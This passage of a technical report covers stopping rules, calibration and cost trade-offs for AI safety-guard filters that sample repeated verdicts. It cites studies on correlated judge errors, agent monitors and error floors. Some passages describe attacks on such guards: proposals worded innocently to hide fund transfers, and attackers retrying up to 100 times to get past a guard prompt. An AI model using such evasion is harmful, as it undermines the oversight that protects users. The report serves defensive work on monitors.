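| Average score θ | +0.96 | −0.15 |
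| Share of problems with a positive score | 99% | 33% |

On GSM8K the distinction hardly matters, because the model favors its candidate on nearly every problem. On AIME the average score is negative, yet the test certified the candidate on 24% of problems at a nominal 5% error. None of the 101 problems without a positive score was certified, so the certificates were right about the individual problems, but they are not evidence that the model gives consistent answers on AIME in general. The AIME figures also depend on the set-up. The limit of 1,024 tokens is short for competition mathematics, and the program took the last whole number in the text when it found no marked answer, so unfinished solutions may account for some of the scatter in the answers.

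To test the population null, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe average the calls on each item into one score and place one bet per item. On AIME this version certified nothing. If calls are the only cost, the best plan is to make one call per item and use as many items as possible. If each new item also costs c_p and each call costs c_r, the best number of calls per item is about

√( (c_p / c_r) · (1 − ρ) / ρ )

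With ρ = 0.30 and items that cost ten times as much as calls, that is about five.

### When calls on one item are independent

Calls on one fixed item are independent if the policy wording and settings stay the same and each call reasons from scratch with fresh random numbers. Then p(x) is constant and ρ is zero, so the certificates from earlier sections correctly limit the error in identifying which verdict the guard returns more often. The correlation of 0.30 appears only when the item is also chosen at random from the benign items. Such an item gets two "unsafe" verdicts in a row 2.67% of the time, whereas independent calls at the average rate of 7.55% would produce two in a row 0.57% of the time.

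Samples that share a prefix are not independent, even for a single item. To save computing, a program might have the guard write the first half of its reasoning once and then draw several endings. Suppose an item has p(x) = 0.3 and the first half of the reasoning settles the verdict. Four fresh calls all return "unsafe" 0.8% of the time, but four endings of one shared beginning do so 30% of the time. The lead-of-four rule would then block 30% of such items instead of 3.3%. The realized null remains valid here, but it now refers to the beginning the guard happened to write, while the operator cares about the item. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe did not measure how large this correlation is in practice.

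Reading the verdict at several points along one chain of reasoning has the same problem. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that these readings share most of the reasoning before them, so their errors are correlated, and a stable answer shows only that one line of reasoning hasn't changed its conclusion.

Pooling verdicts across items is the other common way to lose independence. Suppose an operator estimates the rate of wrong blocks from 1,000 verdicts, 20 on each of 50 benign items. With ρ = 0.30, the estimate is about as precise as one from 149 independent verdicts.

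### Gains and losses from voting in practice

Majority voting usually improves accuracy a little. *SafeLawBench* (2025) tested 20 models on questions about safety and law, and taking a majority vote over each model's answers raised average accuracy for 18 of them. The models whose answers varied most tended to gain most, while accuracy barely changed for those that gave nearly the same answers each time.

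The clearest measurement on a guard-like task comes from Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*. They study decentralized autonomous organizations, whose members vote on proposals that software then carries out. An attacker can describe a proposal innocently while its code transfers the organization's money. The guard, a prompted general model, compares the description with the actions the code would perform, and a majority vote combines several passes. On 144 labeled proposals, the results were:

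| Passes | Recall (share of bad proposals caught) | Precision (share of flags that are correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.2% | 71.9% |
| 3 | 97.7% | 74.1% |
| 5 | 97.7% | 73.5% |
| 7 | 97.7% | 72.9% |

These results are what we would expect from a guard with an error floor. Three passes recovered a few borderline proposals that a single pass had missed, and four more recovered none. About a quarter of the flags were false alarms at every setting. The test set is small, so the floor's exact level is uncertain, but performance clearly did not improve after three passes.

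Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, compared one greedy answer with a vote over five samples. They tested two models of at most a billion parameters, each at two levels of numerical precision, on two sets of mathematics problems. Across the eight combinations, voting corrected a wrong greedy answer on 4% to 12.5% of problems and replaced a right one with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5%. Voting raised overall accuracy in seven combinations. In the eighth, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 9.5%, a difference of six problems out of 200, which could be chance.

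Those votes failed in a way that mostly doesn't apply to a guard. The models' answers were so scattered that the winner had at most two of the five votes in 80% to 90% of the cases where voting did harm. With two labels and five calls, the winner always has at least three. Voting can still hurt a guard when the wrong verdict is more probable than the right one, which can often be the case on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a vote of 64 samples with a single sample on GPQA Diamond, using small models from two families. According to Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the problems for one model and 65.7% for the other.

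Althoubi's experiment shows that letting a model reason before answering can lower the error floor. Althoubi drew eight answers per problem from Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, first with reasoning turned off and then with it turned on, using the same weights. On average, fewer than half the answers were right on 36.9% of problems without reasoning and on 13.6% with it. Safety guards may gain less, since Na's results suggest that a reasoning guard's verdict is mostly determined before it writes anything.

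### Do different guards make different mistakes?

Adding a second guard model can lower the floor, but the reduction is smaller when the two guards' errors are correlated. If both guards had a 3% floor and their errors were independent, a filter that blocked only when both guards' samples favored "unsafe" would have a floor of 0.09%. With an error correlation of 0.43, the floor would be 1.3%. The filter would also let through every harmful item that either guard missed.

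That correlation comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested gates that check an AI agent's actions before they run. The gates were four language-model judges and a set of 174 text-matching rules. Of the test actions, 560 deserved blocking. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those two judges, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

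Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of independent layers:

ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

When a referral to a human counts as a catch, any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules plus one judge were equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1. A crude filter that works differently can therefore add more than another capable model. However, the rules had an advantage because their developers had tuned or patched them on most of the test data. Their miss rate on actions from an outside source was 52.9%. No one in the test tried to evade the rules, either.

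Studies of judges on other tasks also find that their errors overlap strongly. Three of them put the average error correlation into the effective-sample-size formula, with judges in place of calls. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges picked the better of two responses. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used labels in online shopping.

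| Study | Judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, general data | ten, from five open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, safety data | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, safety data | six frontier and five open | 0.25 | 3.1 |
| Kohli | nine, from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

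The strongest models made many of the same errors even though they came from different companies. On the safety data, the three frontier judges averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote reached only 68%. Errors overlapped much less between frontier and small open models, with a correlation of 0.07 on general data. Some of the overlap may come from wrong reference labels, which make every good judge appear to err on the same item.

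Even a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence when the judges' errors are correlated. In Kohli's test, nine judges were right 90.9% of the time when they all agreed, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Direct measurements on dedicated guards are scarce. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guards on about 308,000 web sentences and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 and 0.30 between Llama Guard 3 and those two. These figures include agreement on correct verdicts, so they don't measure how much the guards' errors overlap. But all three guards flagged sentences about transgender people roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences about cisgender people. At least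 one word filter or toxicity classifier had already flagged each of those sentences, so their content may explain part of the gap.

Different models' errors sometimes overlap little. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models searched security logs for traces of an attack and raised 37 distinct false alarms, only one of which came from two models. An operator therefore has to measure the overlap between particular guards on labeled items, and should also check whether the better guard would do as well alone. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) let a second model overrule a vote on mathematics problems. This could improve a weaker model, but the tests didn't establish an advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

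### Changing what the guard reads

Weng and colleagues found that some verdicts change when the policy is reworded but keeps its meaning. A vote over several wordings can therefore average out errors specific to one wording, but it can't remove errors that persist under every wording. *SynthAVE* reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, and concludes that a new prompt adds little compared with a new family.

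Changing what the policy asks for can raise recall far more than voting does. Cai and colleagues first asked GPT-4o whether a proposal's code did anything hidden, and it caught 46.6% of the bad proposals. When the prompt required it to find a supporting passage in the description for every action, recall rose to 83.0%. A further rule that risky actions need an explicit address, amount or named operation raised recall to 100% but lowered precision from 83.9% to 79.3%. On a larger set of 3,864 proposals, that last rule raised recall from 82.4% to 98.3%, compared with the 4.5 points that voting had added.

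More context can give a guard information that repeated calls on the same message cannot. Whether the question about household cleaners is harmful may depend on what the user wrote earlier, and a guard that sees only one message lacks that information on every call. But many guards handle long inputs badly. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 guards and found that some failed badly and others missed unsafe text in the middle of the input. Only gpt-oss-safeguard and PolyGuard continued to work well. Context can also mislead a guard. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* is supposed to judge a chatbot's response, but it repeatedly flagged harmless responses because the user's prompt looked dangerous.

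Retraining targets these errors directly but can introduce new ones. *HaloGuard 2.0* relabeled 19,033 borderline responses as safe and trained on them. This halved the false alarms but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe. To fix this, *HaloGuard 2.0* paired each safe response with a similarly worded unsafe response to the same prompt.

A separate model can also learn to spot a guard's mistakes. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained or prompted models to predict whether a guard's verdict was correct, then tested them on unfamiliar datasets. Models given examples in the prompt did better than always trusting the guard. This held for all three guards tested, though the gains were smaller for the two stronger ones. One fine-tuned model did worse than always trusting those two guards.

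### Sending items to a person

One approach is to send items to human reviewers when the verdicts disagree. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) does this for content moderation, using five copies of one model that each judge from a different perspective. The paper acknowledges that the copies may share blind spots.

Disagreement between verdicts is a poor guide to the error floor, because the guard is consistent on many of the items it gets wrong. Suppose the operator of the guard with the 3% floor sends an item to a reviewer whenever its first three verdicts disagree. The reviewer receives about 15% of benign traffic, but only one in eighteen of those items is awkward, and 73% of awkward items never reach the reviewer. In a study by Tan and colleagues, which Althoubi cites, a detector based on disagreement scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on errors that were the same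 every time, where 0.5 is chance.

Reviewing the confident blocks works much better. In the example with 100 harmful messages in 10,000, the filter blocks 397 messages, 297 of them benign. A reviewer who checked only the blocked messages, or only the blocks that users appealed, would find nearly every wrong block. Wrong allows are harder to find because they are a handful among the thousands of messages that the filter lets through.

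Reviewers also have an error floor, which depends on the question they are asked. In the study by Stranisci and colleagues, two annotators decided whether to remove each of 500 web sentences, sampled to favor those on which the automated systems disagreed. The annotators agreed 85% of the time, for a kappa of only 0.46. Cai and colleagues asked two experts a more factual question, whether a proposal's description matched its code, and the experts agreed on 98.5% of 3,864 proposals.

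## Calibrating a stopping rule on labelled traffic

The error bounds so far do not cover all benign traffic. An SPRT or an anytime-valid certificate can satisfy its bound even when the guard with the 3% floor wrongly blocks 3% of benign messages.

An operator can bound that 3% directly with a calibration set, which consists of items with trusted labels held out for setting a threshold. The operator runs the complete stopping rule on messages that people have labeled benign and counts how many it blocks. This requires no assumptions about the guard's rates or how p(x) varies between items, but the labels must be right and future traffic must resemble the labeled items.

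### Turning score sequences into a threshold

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, developed a method of this kind for AI agents. After each step of a task, a second model called a verifier scores how likely the agent is to succeed, and the program decides whether to stop the agent early. The null hypothesis is that the agent will succeed, which corresponds to a benign item. Stopping an agent that would have succeeded is a false alarm, the equivalent of a wrong block. The method works as follows:

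1. Collect the score sequences of finished tasks whose outcomes are known, and split them at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit a classifier for each step t that predicts from the first t scores whether the task will fail. If it puts the probability of failure at g, the estimated likelihood ratio is M_t = g/(1 − g) × (share of tasks that succeeded)/(share that failed).
3. Compute M_t at every step of the successful tasks in the second half, and record the highest value that each task reaches.
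4. Sort these n highest values and choose one of them as the threshold c. Flag a new task as soon as its M_t exceeds c.

The second factor in M_t removes the base rate of the labelled set. If a quarter of the tasks failed and g is 0.9, the ratio is 9 × 3 = 27. An operator can therefore add harmful items to the first half without distorting the ratio.

A false alarm at any step means that the task's highest value exceeded c, so the highest value is the only number needed from each task. This holds however the scores within a task depend on each other.

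The threshold is the k-th smallest of the n values, where k is the smallest number for which

P( Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k ) ≤ δ

Sadhuka and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the false alarm rate on future tasks is at most α. To see why, let q be the level that successful tasks exceed with probability α. The threshold is too low only if at least k of the n values fall below q. Each value falls below q with probability at most 1 − α, so by the binomial formula, the probability that at least k of them do is at most δ.

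Even the largest of the n values falls below q with probability up to (1 − α)ⁿ. If that is more than δ, no threshold is safe and the program never flags anything. The calibration set therefore needs at least

n = log δ / log(1 − α)

null cases, rounded up. For a filter, these are benign items.

| Limit on wrong blocks, α | Chance that the limit fails, δ | Benign items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 45 |
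| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.05% | 5% | 5,990 |

In the first row, 0.95⁴⁴ is 10.5% and 0.95⁴⁵ is 9.9%, so 45 is the smallest number of items that brings the result below 10%. With 45 items, the threshold is the highest value in the set, and one unusual benign item can raise it above the values of most harmful items. The operator needs at least 77 items to disregard the highest value. These counts don't include the items used to fit the classifier.

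### What E-valuator achieved

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and factual questions. The results on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with a permitted false alarm rate of 40% were:

| Method | False alarms | Failing tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, uncalibrated | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from a randomized form of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
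| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The second method exceeded its limit because Ville's inequality requires an exact likelihood ratio, and the program used an estimate. E-valuator's calibrated threshold compensates for errors in the estimate.

A permitted rate of 40% is far too loose for a safety filter, and the savings were modest. On the MATH problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's correct answers while using 84% of the tokens. Abandoning a random 16% of the tasks before they started would have kept about 84% of the correct answers. The verifiers were weak, though, scoring between 0.59 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

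Sadhuka and colleagues also show that accurate probabilities alone do not control false alarms. Suppose a verifier correctly gives 99% of tasks a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance. Stopping every task with a chance below 1% would stop about half of the tasks that would have succeeded, even though each stopped task had only a 0.5% chance.

### A single threshold does about as well

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared E-valuator with a simpler monitor that raises an alarm the first time a safety score drops below a fixed threshold. They set this threshold in two ways. Conformal risk control limits the false alarm rate on average over possible calibration sets. It takes the most sensitive threshold for which

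(number of false alarms in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The second way requires an upper confidence limit on the false alarm rate to stay below α, which gives the same kind of high-probability guarantee as E-valuator.

Conformal risk control needs fewer labels, only 19 benign items for a 5% limit on the false-positive rate and 1,999 for a 0.05% limit. But it guarantees the limit only on average over many calibration sets, and an operator uses just one. With 19 items, the chance that the filter's actual false-positive rate exceeds 5% can be as high as 0.95¹⁹, or 38%.

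The tests covered mathematics and harmful content:

| Data | What the monitor watched | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, step by step | a Qwen model trained to grade steps |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | conversations in which people tried to elicit harmful answers, turn by turn | Llama Guard's probability of "safe" |
| FineHarm | single responses, token by token | a small Qwen model trained on this dataset |

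Every monitor kept its false alarms within the limit except the version of E-valuator that takes its threshold directly from Ville's inequality. That version exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. Only 26% of those solutions were correct, so the classifiers may have had too few null cases to learn from.

On MATH, the calibrated version of E-valuator and the high-probability single threshold caught similar shares of wrong solutions. E-valuator caught more on Red Teaming, and the single thresholds caught more on FineHarm. The choice of score affected detection more than the choice of method did. Detection was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained for the task, but stayed below 80% on Red Teaming, where the score came from Llama Guard.

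The single thresholds also raised alarms earlier, about halfway through the wrong solutions on MATH, while E-valuator took much longer. Schirmer and colleagues averaged this delay only over the cases each monitor caught, so a monitor looks slower if it catches additional, difficult cases late. That can't fully explain the difference, because on FineHarm the single thresholds were both faster and more sensitive.

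These results seem to conflict with the HotpotQA table, where a calibrated threshold on the raw score caught less than half as many failures as E-valuator. One likely reason is that the HotpotQA verifier wrote its probability as text. Models asked for a probability tend to return a few round numbers, so many tasks get the same score and any threshold puts all of them on the same side. This would explain why the raw-score threshold used only 12 of its permitted 40 percentage points.

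### Calibrating repeated verdicts on one item

All these monitors score a single output as it grows. Each new score reflects new text, so a harmful passage near the end can still trigger an alarm, and the verifier can be deterministic. Resampling a fixed item only improves the estimate of p(x), so the detection rates above are a poor guide to how well it can perform.

The calibration method does carry over, because its proof needs only one number per item. An operator could treat the verdicts as the score sequence:

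1. Label a random sample of past traffic and keep the benign items.
2. Collect 13 verdicts on each, with the same guard, policy wording and temperature as in live use.
3. Replay a rule that allows at a lead of −4 and sends undecided items to a reviewer after 13 calls. Record the highest lead each item reaches before the rule stops.
4. Use these highest leads to choose the lead at which the filter blocks.

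The replay includes the cap, so the operator doesn't have to calculate its effect separately. Thirteen verdicts on each of 300 items count as 300 observations, not 3,900. The operator could also replace the lead with a learned likelihood ratio, which would not depend on the rates assumed in the 20/80 model.

An operator who already has a stopping rule can test it on labelled traffic. Suppose the 20/80 model is exactly right and the filter uses a lead of four, a cap of 13 and a reviewer for undecided items. Its true wrong-block rate is then 0.37%. The next table shows how much labelled traffic is needed to confirm that the rate is below 1% with δ = 5%.

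| Benign items | Most wrong blocks allowed | Chance that the rule passes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 69% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 96% |

The minimum of 299 is therefore too small in practice. If the filter instead followed the majority on undecided items, its true rate would be 0.87%, and it would need roughly 16,000 benign items to have an even chance of passing.

Calibration can't lower an error floor, but it shows the operator how much more human review an error limit below the floor would require. For the guard with the 3% floor, a lead of four easily meets a 5% limit. A 1% limit requires a lead of 12, because a lead of 11 still blocks 1.9% of benign items. With a lead of 12, the filter automatically blocks only 28% of harmful items with p(x) = 0.9, and nearly all the others go to the reviewer.

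*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives a formula for the minimum share of items a system must refer instead of deciding. If the system errs on a share μ of all items and may err on at most a share α of those it decides, it must refer at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all items. With a 3% error rate on benign items and a 1% limit, it must refer about 2% of benign items, even if it could identify its own mistakes perfectly.

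### Searching over many rules

Stored verdicts make it easy to replay hundreds of rules and keep the best, but that rule may have done best by luck on the calibration set. Choosing a rule this way requires a correction if the cap and the allowing lead vary along with the blocking lead, but not if only the blocking lead varies, because the proof covers every possible threshold at once.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) addresses this problem for a two-stage judge. The judge first answers from memory, searches the web if it is uncertain, and abstains if it is still uncertain. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad calibrate the two stages together by limiting the share of errors among all the verdicts the judge gives. That limit holds for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. Because their search tries many pairs, they also report a more cautious version that divides δ by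 the number of pairs. With α = 1% and δ = 5%, dividing by 20 raises the minimum from 299 items to 597, and dividing by 10,000 raises it to 1,215.

Setting a separate threshold for each call requires more benign items. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares this approach with calibrating the highest score, for monitors on image generators. With 13 calls and a 1% limit, each call gets an allowance of 0.077%. Conformal risk control then requires 1,299 benign items, compared with 99 for the highest lead.

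### An experiment with averaged scores

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) combined repeated sampling with calibration in *ConformalGuard*, but they fixed the number of calls. They asked language models for the probability that an email was phishing and averaged the answers. They froze this scoring procedure, then calibrated a 1% false-positive limit on 2,000 legitimate emails.

| Scorer | Unwanted emails caught | Legitimate emails flagged |
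|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one sampled score | 28.5% | 0.49% |
| GPT-4o, average of three | 73.2% | 0.51% |
| GPT-4o, temperature zero | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| BERT, a small model trained on the task | 99.5% | 0.6% |

Averaging more than doubled the share of unwanted emails caught, while the rate of false flags hardly changed. Training a small classifier helped far more than resampling a large general model. However, BERT may have scored well partly by learning to recognize which collection an email came from. A simple classifier could identify the collection with 97.7% accuracy, and some collections contained only phishing.

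### Calibrating each score separately

Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, calibrate individual scores instead of whole sequences. In their setting, a model writes a program, visible tests score it, and the model tries again, up to ten times. The system has to decide when to release a program. The null hypothesis is that the model can't solve the task at all, so any release would be an error.

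They first collect a pool of wrong programs that nevertheless scored well. A new score S gets the p-value

(1 + number of pool scores at least as high as S) / (pool size + 1)

The system then treats each p-value as a bet, so small p-values increase the accumulated evidence and large ones reduce it. It releases the program when the evidence reaches 1/α. Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false release to α, provided that on an unsolvable task the next score is never more likely to be high than a random draw from the pool, whatever the earlier scores were.

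On held-out programming tasks, 30 of them unsolvable and 148 solvable, the results were:

| Rule | Unsolvable tasks with a release | Solvable tasks with a release |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence over several attempts, α = 10% | 0% | 77.0% |
| First p-value below 10% | 0% | 0% |
| First p-value below 20% | 6.7% | 99.3% |
| Model's own confidence | 76.7% | 78.4% |
| Stable high score | 23.3% | 93.2% |

A single p-value could never fall below 10%. Of the 170 programs in the pool, 24 had passed every visible test, so even a perfect score gave a p-value of 14.6%. Accumulating evidence over several attempts solved that problem. But zero errors in 30 tasks is limited support, since the true error rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence.

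One of the examples shows how the assumption can fail. On a pattern-matching task, all ten programs were wrong and scored 0.967, a score that only about a fifth of the pool matched. After a few such scores, the next one was far more likely to be 0.967 than a score drawn at random from the pool. The evidence grew by 18.5% per attempt and reached 5.5, short of the required 10. At that pace, the system would have released a wrong program on the fourteenth attempt, so the limit of ten attempts prevented the error.

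A guard that keeps returning "unsafe" on the same benign question would cause the same problem. Comparing each verdict with a benign pool counts every repetition as new evidence, whereas calibrating on the highest lead counts the whole run as one observation. Cho and Sun do bound the effect of small departures from their assumption. If each p-value's distribution is off by at most ε and no bet can multiply the evidence by more than M, the error over T attempts is at most α(1 + Mε)^T. With α = 10%, ε = 5%, M = 2 and ten attempts, the bound is 26%.

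### Wrong labels and missing items

Random labeling errors mostly make a filter block too little, because harmful items mislabeled as benign reach high leads and push the threshold up. If 1% of the items labeled benign are really harmful and the limit on wrong blocks is 0.5%, the filter can block only about half of such harmful items.

In experiments with related methods, incorrect calibration labels also made systems abstain more often. *SCOPE* (2026) flipped up to 20% of the calibration labels for language models that judge pairs of answers. The error rate stayed below its 10% limit, but many of the judges ended up accepting almost no verdicts. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), flipping 5% of the labels made the system abstain on nearly half of the questions, and flipping 10% left it answering only 8.5% of them.

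Systematic errors are more dangerous. The wording that misleads the guard may also mislead the annotators, so that they label some of the awkward benign questions harmful. Those questions then drop out of the benign set, and the threshold is set too low. For the guard with the 3% floor, mislabeling a third of the awkward questions would lower the measured rate of wrong blocks to about 2%.

The way an operator collects benign items can have the same effect. Bista and colleagues point out that confirmed legitimate emails are often ones the system has already cleared. A calibration sample made up only of messages the filter previously allowed would leave out the benign messages it tends to block. The filter could then appear to have no wrong blocks, so the sample has to include blocked traffic.

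### Changing traffic and adapting users

The guarantee applies to traffic like the calibration set. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate Enron emails and tested it on those from another collection, it flagged 2.1% instead of the permitted 1%. They also give a general limit: if the distribution of benign items shifts by ε, measured as the largest change in the probability of any event, the wrong-block rate can rise to at most α + ε. For example, if chemistry students preparing for exams raise the share of awkward questions from 3% to 6% of benign traffic, a 5% limit could rise to 8%.

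A large shift in the data can make a threshold useless. Kotte calibrated language models on one dataset and applied them to another, and the error rate exceeded its target in 14 of 16 cases. Continually adjusting the threshold with labeled feedback didn't help in those cases, though it worked well when the data changed gradually. An operator therefore needs to collect fresh labels regularly and recalibrate fully after any change to the guard, the policy wording or the sampling settings.

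Attackers who rewrite harmful messages can defeat a bound on wrong allows, but they do not affect the bound on wrong blocks, which concerns only benign items. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) searched for guard prompts that let through as many benign items as possible while keeping missed attacks below a certified limit. They then gave an attacker up to 100 attempts per attack and counted the attack as missed if any attempt got through. The share of missed attacks rose to 80% with two prompts from ordinary optimization methods. It stayed at or below 7% with one prompt certified at a 10% limit, but that prompt blocked 42% of benign items. Jawad and colleagues stress that their guarantee does not cover repeated attempts.

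### Too few harmful items

The same method bounds wrong allows, using harmful items instead of benign ones. Schirmer and colleagues did this for their single threshold on MATH and kept missed errors within the limit, but strict limits caused many false alarms.

The difficulty is finding enough harmful items. Showing that a filter misses at most 1% of them with δ = 5% takes at least 299 harmful items, and the filter must catch all of them. If 1% of messages are harmful, an operator has to label about 29,900 random messages to find that many, and if 0.1% are harmful, about 299,000. The five misses among 50 suicide-forum posts in Karnam and Joshi's test are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 20%.

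Jawad and colleagues therefore set limits of 10% to 30% on missed attacks. Even so, their simpler method, which certifies prompts from a fixed list of 20, found no acceptable prompt in four of twelve settings.

Operators can get more harmful examples from public collections or by paying people to write attacks, but the bound then covers attacks like those, which may differ from what users send. The overall miss rate can also hide failures on rare subjects. A filter that misses every message about one kind of harm can still have an overall miss rate of 1% if that kind makes up 1% of the harmful items. A separate 1% bound for each of twelve hazard categories would take at least 3,588 harmful items, 299 in each.

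## Cost, latency and the design of deployed filters

Calibration measures a stopping rule's error rates, but an operator still has to choose among rules that differ in their errors and number of calls. One way to compare them is to assign a weight to each call, second of delay, wrong block and wrong allow.

### When another call is worth its price

Let h be the probability that an item is harmful, given the verdicts so far. Write L_A for the loss from a wrong allow and L_B for the loss from a wrong block. If the operator stops now, the expected loss is h · L_A for allowing and (1 − h) · L_B for blocking. A further call costs c, which covers the computing and the user's waiting time. The smallest expected loss from this point on is

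V(h) = min{ h · L_A, (1 − h) · L_B, c + E[V(h′)] }

where h′ is the probability of harm after the next verdict. The operator should call again only if the expected fall in loss exceeds c.

The formula defines V in terms of itself, but a limit on the number of calls makes it easy to solve by backward induction. After the last permitted call, the operator can only block or allow, so the loss is known. The operator can then use that loss to calculate V one call earlier, and so on back to the start.

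Suppose 10% of a batch of doubtful messages are harmful, and the operator can call the 20/80 guard up to three times on each. Wrongly blocking a message costs $1, wrongly allowing one costs $10, and each call costs 12 cents, mostly for delay.

| Verdicts so far | Chance of harm | Loss if the operator stops | Loss if the operator calls again | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 90.0¢ | 46.7¢ | call |
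| one "unsafe" | 30.8% | 69.2¢ | 56.6¢ | call |
| one "safe" | 2.7% | 27.0¢ | 28.2¢ | allow |
| two "unsafe" | 64% | 36.0¢ | 48.0¢ | block |
| one of each | 10% | 90.0¢ | 50.0¢ | call |

The best rule allows a message if the first verdict is "safe" and blocks it if the first two are "unsafe". If the first is "unsafe" and the second is "safe", a third call breaks the tie. This rule costs 46.7 cents per message, compared with 50 cents for a single call and 55.8 cents for a majority of three.

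After one "unsafe" verdict, a program that looked only one call ahead would stop too early. If only one more call were available, the operator would block regardless of the verdict, so that call would be useless. The second call is worth making because a "safe" verdict would lead to a third call, which could change the decision.

Li and colleagues let the penalty for delay grow as a power of the total waiting time. If it grows with the square of the wait, the fifth call adds nine times as much penalty as the first, so the program should accept weaker evidence the longer a user has waited. A high delay penalty also favors making the calls in parallel, in one or two rounds.

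### One harmful message in a thousand

Harmful messages are much rarer in ordinary traffic than in that batch. If one message in a thousand is harmful, the odds of harm start at 1 to 999, and each step in the 20/80 guard's lead multiplies or divides them by four.

| Lead | Chance that the message is harmful |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.025% |
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 6.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% |
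| 5 | 50.6% |
| 6 | 80.4% |

When one message in a thousand is harmful, a lead of four "harmful" verdicts means about a 20% chance that the message is harmful, compared with 72% when one in a hundred is. At a lead of five, the message is about as likely to be benign as harmful. After a single "safe" verdict, the chance that it is harmful is one in 4,000.

A filter that requires the same confidence to allow a message as to block it can allow every message when harmful ones are rare. Li and colleagues study rules of this kind, which stop once either answer is probable enough, and show that the prior odds shift both stopping thresholds. If the rule requires 99% confidence and one message in a thousand is harmful, every message is already 99.9% likely to be benign, so the rule stops before the first classifier call.

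Assigning a dollar loss to each error and each call gives a more sensible answer. Suppose a wrong block costs $1 and a call costs 2 cents. The next table compares four rules at two possible costs for a wrong allow.

| Rule | Loss per message, wrong allow at $100 | Loss per message, wrong allow at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything without calling | 10.0¢ | 100.0¢ |
| Lead of four in either direction | 13.7¢ | 14.0¢ |
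| Allow at −1, block at 7 | 5.8¢ | 28.3¢ |
| Allow at −3, block at 7 | 10.2¢ | 11.6¢ |

If a wrong allow costs $100, the lead-of-four rule is worse than having no filter. It makes very few errors, but its calls cost 13.2 cents per message, and nearly all of them are on benign messages. The best rule at that price allows at a lead of −1, blocks at 7, and averages 1.7 calls per message. It also lets through a quarter of the harmful messages, which is hard to accept unless a wrong allow really costs no more than $100. If a wrong allow costs $1,000, the best rule allows only at a lead of −3 and lets through 1.6% of the harmful messages.

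The blocking lead is seven in both cases. At a high lead the operator is going to block anyway, so another call is useful only as protection against a wrong block, and whether it is worth making depends on L_B and c. In real traffic the later calls would be worth less than in this model, because the benign items that reach a high lead are mostly those the guard consistently gets wrong.

A sensible stopping rule starts each message close to the threshold for allowing it and far from the threshold for blocking it, so the operator needs less evidence to allow a message than to block it.

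Google researchers Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built a similar preference into the classifiers in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set thresholds by minimizing a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Each weight combines the loss from one error with how common that kind of message is. If one message in a thousand is an attack, weights of 50 and 5 imply that a missed attack is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm on ordinary traffic, the same ratio as in the first column of the table.

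### Why a different guard can be worth more than another call

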